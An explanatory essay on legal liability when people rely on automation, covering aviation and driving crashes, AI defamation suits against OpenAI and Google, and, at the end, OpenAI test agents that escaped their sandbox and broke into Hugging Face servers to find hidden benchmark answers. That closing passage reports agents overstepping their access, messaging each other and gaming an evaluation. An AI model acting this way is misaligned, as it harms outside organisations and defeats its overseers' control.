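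The Cour d'appel de Paris' summary of the faults it found, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four for Airbus. The cockpit display didn't show crews early on why their instruments were failing. Airbus had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall, although experts said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It rated the sensor fault "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have grounded the aircraft, and it was slow to inform airlines. Air France had failed to train its crews for this situation or pass on the lessons of repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009. The judges held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors caused the crash.

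French law made that finding easier to reach against a company than against an individual. Since 2000, an individual who only indirectly caused a death is guilty of this crime only if they committed a serious fault, but a company can be convicted for ordinary negligence. The rule works against the crumple zone because the organisation, which is further from the accident, faces the greater risk of conviction.

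DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Relatives welcomed this finding as clearing the pilots' names. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the investigators' account, and assigning the pilots no blame may distort what happened as much as assigning them all of it. The judges fined each company the maximum of €225,000, which Insurance Journal puts at a few minutes of revenue. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, and Air France said it would appeal too. According to Airways, that court will not revisit the facts but can uphold the conviction, annul it, or order another trial.

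### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to leave a task to it, without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simple simulated cockpit. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it, although both groups could see the same instruments.

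People monitor a system less well when it is mostly reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants tracked a target and managed fuel while a computer monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability varied. They had no trouble catching failures when monitoring the engines was their only task. This suggests that people direct their attention where it seems useful, which is normally sensible.

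The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 2,000 actions, and a user needs 30 seconds to check each action. Catching one mistake takes nearly 17 hours. If the developer makes the agent ten times more reliable, it takes almost 170 hours. Each improvement makes checking feel more pointless, although a mistake may be just as bad.

If a mistake would cost $100,000, spending 17 hours to check all 2,000 of the product's actions would still be worthwhile, so a court could reasonably call it careless to skip the check. But few people can read 1,999 harmless actions and stay alert for the next one. A designer can make the job manageable by having the product stop for approval only at irreversible actions. If one action in 50 is irreversible, the user has 40 to check, which takes 20 minutes. Users can't make that change unless the product offers it.

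People can be at fault for a lapse even if it was predictable. Speeding is predictable, and we still fine people for it. The research provides the strongest excuse for people whose minds wandered after an uneventful hour, and a weaker one for those who chose to do something else.

### The Uber test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television programme.

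The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to avoid false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. In practice, only Vasquez could have stopped the car in time.

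The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and the lack of an adequate way to deal with their complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. The board found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight also contributed.

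In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. Vasquez controlled where she looked, she knew the rule against phones, and watching the road was her job, so it's fair to call her at fault. But Uber had designed a system in which one bored employee was the last safeguard against a known weakness in its software, and she was the only person prosecutors charged.

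### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-developed American case about relying on automation involves an ordinary owner rather than a paid operator. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts the parties agreed on.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering. Because the car wasn't on a highway, the cruise control had a limit of 45 mph, and McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. The car displayed a message that it would not brake while he pressed the pedal. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached for it as the road ended at a T-junction. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian,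 but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It struck the Tahoe, which hit 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He also admitted he had known before the crash that stopping at signs was his job. But he said he had expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. According to Fortune (2025), he testified at the trial, "I trusted the technology too much."

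The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla could have expected that. They relied mainly on three features of the design:

- **Driver monitoring.** The car judged attention by the pressure of the driver's hands on the wheel, which can't reveal where the driver is looking. An expert for the victims, Mary Cummings, said that a camera would have noticed McGee's inattention sooner. In three months of ownership, he had ignored warnings often enough for Autopilot to lock him out 23 times. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned it on again.
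- **Where Autopilot could run.** The manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and similar roads with limited access. Tesla nonetheless let drivers use it on country roads like this one.
- **Warnings and braking.** The car had detected the danger but neither alerted McGee nor slowed down. The lawyers also argued that Tesla had not made the system's limits clear to drivers.

The plaintiffs also cited Tesla's marketing. A company video had said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk compared human drivers to elevator operators and said that monitoring the driver doesn't help much once a system is far more reliable than a person. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's remarks, and he said Musk had not influenced his purchase. The marketing was therefore stronger evidence of what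 Tesla encouraged drivers to believe than of why McGee reached for his phone.

Tesla blamed McGee alone. In a statement that Fortune reported at the start of the trial, the company said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". The victims' experts had conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in any car, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

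In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida generally makes a defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million of this. Insurance Journal reports that $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with both. Jurors also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and were not based on Tesla's 33% share of the fault. They made up more than four-fifths of Tesla's total of about $243 million.

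Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the case is still pending.

### The arguments on appeal

Tesla argues that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Business groups develop this argument in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Florida law requires juries to judge a product by the technology that existed when it was built. The groups say the missing features weren't standard in 2019, and that no car then on sale would have prevented this crash. Braking for objects outside the lane might also have made cars stop suddenly for no reason, causing rear-end collisions.

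Their best argument concerns incentives. The victims say that this car needed driver-facing cameras and restrictions on where it could go because it had Autopilot, not that every 2019 car needed them. If so, Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by leaving out a feature that may save lives, and other carmakers might do the same.

One answer is that adding the feature changed how people drove. After reviewing Tesla crashes, the federal road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it more than its checks on them justified. It can be reasonable to require a carmaker that introduces a new temptation to guard against it, as long as the safeguard is practical. Some safeguards look practical here. The software had already limited the car's cruise control to 45 mph because the car wasn't on a highway, so it could tell one kind of road from another. Since 2017, General Motors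 had sold a hands-free system that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver's eyes with a camera. That year the NTSB also recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

The victims argued before trial that a manufacturer has to anticipate ordinary carelessness, and that Tesla's defect only had to be a substantial cause of the crash. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, said that locking a driver out for a week after three forced shutdowns would have prevented the crash. His proposal is persuasive because Tesla had recorded McGee's behaviour in detail. It also avoids the dispute about emergency braking, because it requires nothing that cars couldn't do in 2019.

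Tesla's case looks stronger on punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, stresses that Florida reserves them for conduct close to criminal manslaughter. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of a driver who died using Autopilot seek punitive damages. The court reasoned that the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. The federal judges must normally follow Florida's courts on Florida law.

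Even if the judges allow punitive damages, they may reduce them. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which permits up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters apply it to the company's $42.57 million share, which permits $127.71 million, and cite a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the defendant's reduced share. If the judges agree with Tesla's supporters, the award would fall by more than $72 million without any change to the jury's finding of who was at fault.

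Tesla's conduct in the litigation doesn't help its argument that it behaved responsibly. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla, asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive award.

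### Selling a system as capable and defending it as an assistant

Tesla's two descriptions of Autopilot are compatible if read carefully, because a system can steer well on most roads and still need a human to watch it. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, in which the car controls steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for everything. But Tesla benefits from both descriptions, because buyers pay more for a car that seems to drive itself, and after a crash the company can say that it only ever sold an assistant.

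How the car is described also affects how much care a driver owes other people. If it is described as an assistant, the driver has to watch the road as closely as in any other car, and looking down for a phone is clearly negligent. If the maker has led ordinary people to believe that the car avoids collisions by itself, relying on it becomes more reasonable. A jury may then assign the driver less fault, and it is harder for the maker to argue that the reliance was unforeseeable. Under the consumer-expectations test for defective design, the maker's promises also help set the standard its product must meet.

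Tesla's warnings help it most against a driver who understood them, as McGee largely did. They help less against evidence of how drivers in general behave. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought that an Autopilot car could drive itself. Tesla could say that 93% understood, but at the same rate, about 70,000 of a million owners would be relying on something the car couldn't do, exposing pedestrians to a risk they never agreed to.

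A new case will test how much a driver can do before the maker is no longer liable. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that her family has sued both Tesla and the driver over an allegedly defective design. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. McGee never pressed his by more than 20%, and Autopilot kept steering. The Texas driver's argument that he was relying on the car looks much weaker if he was also pressing the accelerator to the floor, perhaps by mistake.

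### Radiologists who disagree with an AI system

Doctors have the opposite problem as well, because a jury may blame them for *not* relying on a machine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,334 American adults, who read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. Some read that no AI was involved. Others read that an AI system had also missed the problem, or that it had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. In two further versions, participants also learned how often the system was wrong. The figures show how many thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, which the researchers treated as siding with the patient:

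| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 56% | 65% |
| AI system missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI system missed it too, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI system flagged it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| AI system flagged it, radiologist disagreed, and half of its flags are wrong | 49% | 73% |

Radiologists who made an error took most of the blame whether or not the system was right, and clearly more when it was right. Agreeing with the system when it was wrong gave them little protection, because the differences between the first two rows could easily be chance.

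This gives doctors a reason to follow the system even when they think it's mistaken. If half of its flags are false, doctors who follow them will put patients through unnecessary scans or biopsies, and those patients will probably never sue. Telling people about the false alarms might reduce this pressure. Doing so cut the share siding with the patient from 73% to 49% in the brain bleed story, but by only six points in the cancer story, so a radiologist's lawyer couldn't count on it.

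An earlier study, by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer in 2021, found a similar asymmetry in treatment decisions. About 2,000 Americans read stories in which an AI system recommended a drug dose to a doctor. Participants judged doctors who followed advice to give the standard dose more reasonable than doctors who rejected it. When the system recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not make the doctor seem more reasonable in the same way.

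Participants in both studies answered alone after reading a short story in which a patient was harmed. They never saw the many cases in which a doctor overruled a bad recommendation and the patient was unharmed. Real jurors won't see those cases either, unless the defence presents them. Hospitals could help by recording how often their doctors correctly disagree with the software.

### Britain's rule for cars that drive themselves

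Britain has tried to define the driver's duty in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the seat (the "user-in-charge") generally commits no offence because of how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the company responsible under the authorisation answers to the regulator. The user must still be fit to drive and is responsible for matters such as insurance. The government expects to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

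Under the older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates the victim directly and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. A victim in Angulo's position wouldn't have to prove how the software had failed.

The rules would not have helped McGee or Vasquez. Both had to watch the road, so neither car was travelling autonomously in the Act's sense, and ordinary driving offences would have applied. The same is true for anyone using a driver-assistance system in Britain. But the Act does make it an offence to market a car that isn't authorised as self-driving in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

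Fault is harder to judge when an authorised car asks the user to take control. Once the time allowed for responding runs out, the user is legally the driver again. Someone who was lawfully reading a book half a minute earlier then has to understand a situation that the car couldn't handle, much as the crew of Flight 447 did. The Law Commission, which recommended the scheme with its Scottish counterpart, wanted cars to qualify only if they could at least come to a controlled stop when nobody responded.

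## Who is at fault for a false statement that no person wrote

Drivers can be at fault for trusting a car too much because they owe care to everyone else on the road, but readers rarely owe anyone such care. Suppose a café owner is about to hire an architecture firm, then reads in an AI-generated summary that the firm once settled a fraud lawsuit. The lawsuit never existed, but the café owner does nothing wrong by hiring somebody else. No person wrote the sentence that lost the firm the job, so if anyone is at fault, it's probably the company whose system produced it.

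Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, because the chatbot misled the person who sued. The architecture firm's claim would be for defamation, because it would concern a system's statements about the firm to somebody else.

### What the plaintiff must prove

American states word their defamation rules differently, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact that would damage the plaintiff's reputation. The statement must have reached someone other than the plaintiff, which lawyers call publication. The plaintiff must also prove fault and harm, though some states presume harm for the most serious accusations.

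The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person or an ordinary business usually has to prove negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court derived this rule from the First Amendment in 1964, so no state can relax it. Even in California, where a company can't argue that its AI acted autonomously, a senator suing over a chatbot's claims would have to prove that people at the company acted with actual malice.

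When a newspaper publishes a false statement, a court can examine what the reporter and editor knew. A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, and the user normally sees the result before anyone at the company does. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cautions that words such as "hallucinate" and "lie" wrongly suggest that the system acts consciously. If courts required proof that a human had the particular sentence in mind and knew it was false, public figures could hardly ever win defamation suits over a model's statements.

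### Notice in place of knowledge

The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a way around this in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). That March, he had asked ChatGPT about a public figure he calls R.R. According to CJR, a journalism magazine, the answer included a false statement that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and an invented Reuters quotation supporting it.

In an excerpt, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh accepts that a company is very unlikely to know about such a falsehood when it designs the program. But if R.R. writes to tell the company that the quotation appears nowhere and that no court has any record of the case, someone there knows about the falsehood. If the company then does nothing and the program keeps producing the accusation, the company is publishing a statement it knows to be false, or at least recklessly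 ignoring that possibility.

Volokh compares AI companies to booksellers. A bookseller who keeps selling a book after learning that it contains a libel is liable, despite not having written it. Volokh thinks AI companies should be at least as liable, because they built the program that made up the libel.

The company could check each answer against a list of known falsehoods before showing it to the user. Such a filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences. Volokh would require only reasonable efforts, and would make the company prove that filtering is impractical. He doubts that a company whose model can pass the bar exam could prove this. He would not require the company to investigate real disputes, such as when a credible newspaper reports an allegation and the subject denies it.

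The theory helps only people who find out what the system is generating about them. The architecture firm might never learn why the café owner stopped calling. Notice also applies only to what comes after it, so the company isn't liable on this theory for the damage that led R.R. to complain.

### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court decided the first of these cases to get past the preliminary stage. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out the facts, which were very unfavorable to the plaintiff.

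Frederick Riehl edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a campaign group. On May 3, 2023, the foundation sued Washington State's attorney general. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. Then he opened a new conversation and pasted a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. When he entered the link again, it produced a summary in which an unnamed treasurer had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl asked whether it could read the document. It said it could, and this time named the embezzler as Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's.

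Riehl had the real complaint and knew that Walters had never been the treasurer. He asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters, and it supplied one. He looked up the case number it gave him and found an unrelated case. The foundation's head confirmed that the story was invented. Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts and couldn't reproduce the error.

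OpenAI had warned Riehl of possible errors when he signed up and in its terms of use. It also warned under the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held, in reasoning Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact without checking. Riehl had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional" answers, the lawsuit he had asked about was newer than anything in the model's training data, and he hadn't believed the output.

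Cason also found that Walters hadn't shown fault. He had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he hadn't challenged OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent man wouldn't release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that knowing you can make mistakes isn't negligence, and that Walters was asking for strict liability. She found that he was a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice, and nothing suggested that anyone at OpenAI could have known what Riehl would see.

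He also had no damages to recover. He conceded that the episode hadn't harmed him, and he couldn't seek punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to learn much from. That's true of the part about the reader, since few people ask a chatbot about a document they already have. The ruling on negligence could matter more, but it depended on one unchallenged expert. A better-prepared plaintiff could have asked why the system described the link's contents just after detecting that it couldn't open the link.

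### Readers who believed it

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the evidence that Walters lacked. PPC Land reports that the company noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some said they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued it. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the company's complaint alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, cited pages that reported no such lawsuit.

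Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and its lawyers sent a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses for 2024. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judge held that Google had acted too late because the letter had already shown that the case qualified for federal court. No later ruling appears to have been reported. If the state court treats Wolf River as a private business, the company would have to prove only negligence, and it can name customers who believed the summary.

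Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further against Google, although his evidence so far is thinner. His complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include claims that he was convicted of violating a restraining order, sexually assaulted a minor, took part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol, and shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true. On July 24, 2026, Meghan Adams, a Delaware judge, refused to dismiss the case. Starbuck cites what Google's older chatbot, Bard, produced in 2023 only as evidence that Google had long known about the problem, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as concerning Bard.

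Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, called the subject a new frontier but decided Google's motion to dismiss on established defamation law. On such a motion, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Google argued that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. Adams answered that two people had approached him about things Google's AI had told them, and that he didn't yet have to name them. She also accepted his allegation that the AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a system that he himself said constantly makes things up. Adams wrote that she could not assume, in Google's favour, that the system never told the truth.

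To show actual malice, Starbuck relies on notice to Google, much as Volokh suggested. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging Google executives. A Google employee corresponded with him and later told him she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and might have reached the people who could stop them.

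That could be difficult to prove, since the accusations kept changing. No one at Google would learn from a letter about a false assault claim that its AI would soon invent a shooting. If notice has to concern the particular falsehood, a victim's complaints would never cover the next one from a system that makes up something new each week. If a general complaint is enough, the only safe response may be to stop the system from discussing the person at all, which would also remove accurate information about a public figure.

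Starbuck also alleges that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but wouldn't dismiss it. She reasoned that an AI system might be able to examine its own programming, find that somebody had designed it to defame Starbuck, and report this accurately.

That assumption is generous, even for this stage. A language model generates sentences about itself in the same way as sentences about anyone else. In the *Walters* conversation, ChatGPT first said that it couldn't read linked documents and soon afterwards said that it could. A system can sometimes describe itself correctly, for instance if its instructions contain the information, but repeated questions about political bias make a confession of bias a likely reply. Google's training records and internal messages would be much better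 evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them. If they showed a plan to defame him, the case would no longer be about an AI error, because people at Google would have chosen the result.

Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, as Volokh's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported, but lost when the judge looked at the evidence. Starbuck could still lose at that stage too. Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly because Cason had a full record, and because Delaware, unlike Georgia in Cason's reading, doesn't require that a reader actually believed the statement.

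An Illinois case could be a cleaner test of notice. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", and later as having murdered three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such thing. After a judge let part of the case proceed, he filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that the false claims continued into late September, long after he told Google about them. One of the newer statements again describes a life sentence, so Google couldn't easily call it a new error. Keene has yet to prove any of this.

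### Germany treats the words as the company's own

In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich addressed whose statement an AI summary is, a question American judges have so far avoided. Google's AI Overviews had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reports that the system had confused them with disreputable firms, and that none of the pages it linked to made that association. The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop, then went to court.

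German courts had held Google only indirectly responsible for ordinary search results, because they treated the results as other people's content that Google helps users find. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) explains that the Munich judges treated AI Overviews differently because they combine material from several sites into "independent, new, and substantive statements". The judges held Google directly responsible, since it alone controls the system and could compare a summary with its source pages. The ruling goes further than Volokh's bookshop comparison, because a bookseller sells books that other people wrote.

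The judges issued a temporary injunction forbidding Google to repeat the claims and ordered it to pay 80% of the legal costs. They didn't have to find that anybody at Google knew the claims were false or had been careless, because German law lets a court stop a false statement without proof of fault. To get damages, the publishers would normally have to prove fault. The ruling therefore settles who made the statements more clearly than who was to blame. Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors and that it would appeal.

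The Regional Court of Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025, after Grok falsely stated on X that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The judges attributed the statement to xAI.

### Three ways to describe the error

In the United States, authorship also decides whether a company can use Section 230, which OpenAI has invoked in the Raine case. The law doesn't protect a company that helped create the false statement.

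Google's spokesman called most of Starbuck's complaints a matter of "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land. Calling an error a hallucination suggests a known weakness of the technology that nobody chose, which helps a company argue that it was not at fault. *Walters* shows how well that can work. But a company that uses the term also concedes that its own system made up the words, which leaves little room for a Section 230 defense. And the word "addressed" would help Starbuck if he proves that the falsehoods continued in 2025.

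Google argued in court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, as Brittain (2025) reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. His lawyer called this "victim blaming". If Google's account is true, it is a good defence, because a person who provokes a false statement about himself and is the only one to read it has no claim. The argument might even help with Section 230 if a user typed in an accusation and the system merely repeated it, but a question that leads a model to invent an accusation doesn't supply the accusation. The argument also doesn't fit Wolf River's customers, who were only looking up a contractor.

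Security Management reports that, after the Munich ruling, Google said AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". This description is the most useful one for a Section 230 defense. If a website falsely calls someone a thief and the summary accurately quotes it, the accusation came from another provider. The defense is harder to make when the summary rewrites or combines its sources, and it fails if no source contains the claim, which is what Wolf River and Keene allege. A false citation probably makes the harm worse, because "according to Wikipedia" gives readers a reason to believe the claim. As a safeguard, a company that says its summaries reflect certain pages could have a program check each summary against those pages.

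So a company's best argument for immunity is that its system only passed on other people's words, while its best argument against actual malice is that the system unexpectedly made them up. It can make both arguments, but they will rarely both fit the same false sentence. In *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion recorded in July, Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer explained why they think Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated content at all. The companies may suspect the same, since OpenAI's brief in *Walters* didn't cite the law and Google's three arguments in *Starbuck* didn't include it.

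### What a warning proves

Cason counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favour, both as a reason not to believe the output and as evidence of care. Walters's side had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting it may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025).

The comparison fairly states the traditional law. Volokh, in *Large Libel Models*, points out that a newspaper can't protect itself by printing on its front page that some of its stories may be wrong. People who pass on a rumour can be liable even if they say they don't believe it. Users who agree to a warning can't waive the rights of the person the false statement is about. A label saying that the text is fiction could work, but Volokh notes that this would be a poor business model for companies that advertise their chatbots as reliable.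 The Munich judges made a similar point when Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers.

A general warning also becomes less useful to readers as the system improves. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about whether particular people have criminal records, with the same warning under each answer, and gets one wrong. A reader who ignores the warning will be right 999 times, so it's hardly unreasonable to believe the one false answer. A warning about the particular answer is much more useful. Riehl got one when ChatGPT told him that it couldn't open the link, and that ought to count for more than the general warning under the text box.

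The warning shows that the company knew some answers would be wrong, but that almost certainly doesn't prove actual malice, because the plaintiff must show that the company was aware this particular statement was probably false. Similarly, an editor who expects a few errors a year isn't reckless about every article. Letters like Starbuck's can make a company aware that a particular statement is probably false.

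The warning helps the plaintiff more in a negligence case because, like a safeguard against misuse, it is evidence that the company foresaw the problem. The plaintiff still has to show that a reasonable company would have done more, and Goldman points out that a market leader largely sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it. Newspapers make mistakes too, but they check stories before printing them. OpenAI's expert said that nobody could feasibly monitor the accuracy of every answer as the model generates it. That argument is weaker for the small share of answers that accuse a named person of a crime. The evidence in *Walters* also concerned a 2023 model with no internet access. A company whose chatbot can search court records and news reports would find it harder to explain why it didn't check them.

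AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends Cason's ruling on the grounds that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what chatbots tell them, since a journalist who prints a chatbot's invention can be liable for it. That works reasonably well for journalists. But the café owner who quietly hires another architect has published nothing and owes the firm nothing, so if a warning excuses the AI company, the firm bears the whole loss. The Munich judges held Google responsible partly for this reason, since the publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites for statements that had never appeared on them.

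## Whether a company is responsible when its AI agent breaks into other computers

The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were taking part in their makers' own tests, unlike Google's summaries, which harmed the Munich publishers while doing the job Google had released them to do. No customer had asked the agents for anything, so a company explaining such a break-in has no user to blame. It can attribute the break-in to the model, its own staff or a contractor, and some companies gave more than one of these explanations.

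### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, using a set of difficult tasks with hidden answers. The models got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

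In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" and the models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. "Unprecedented" suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, and "hyperfocused" suggests that the models were overzealous. But the company also wrote that its usual safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", a decision people made because they wanted to know what the models could do without them.

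In August, OpenAI gave a more detailed explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It called the models' actions "misaligned", meaning contrary to the goals of their tasks, and warned that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also changed the chronology. Agents had first reached the internet on May 26, and in late May an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests, but the leaders handling the repair didn't understand what the earlier team had seen. Within days, the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI conceded in its technical report, quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

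OpenAI also described how its own choices had shaped the models. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training rewarded them for it. So "no human directed" is true of the choice of Hugging Face as a target, but people at OpenAI chose the training, the nearly impossible tasks and which safeguards to remove.

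State officials described the same events as an omission. In an August 4 letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote that the company had "failed to confirm" that its isolated test environment really was isolated. In this account, the agent escaped because the company did not check.

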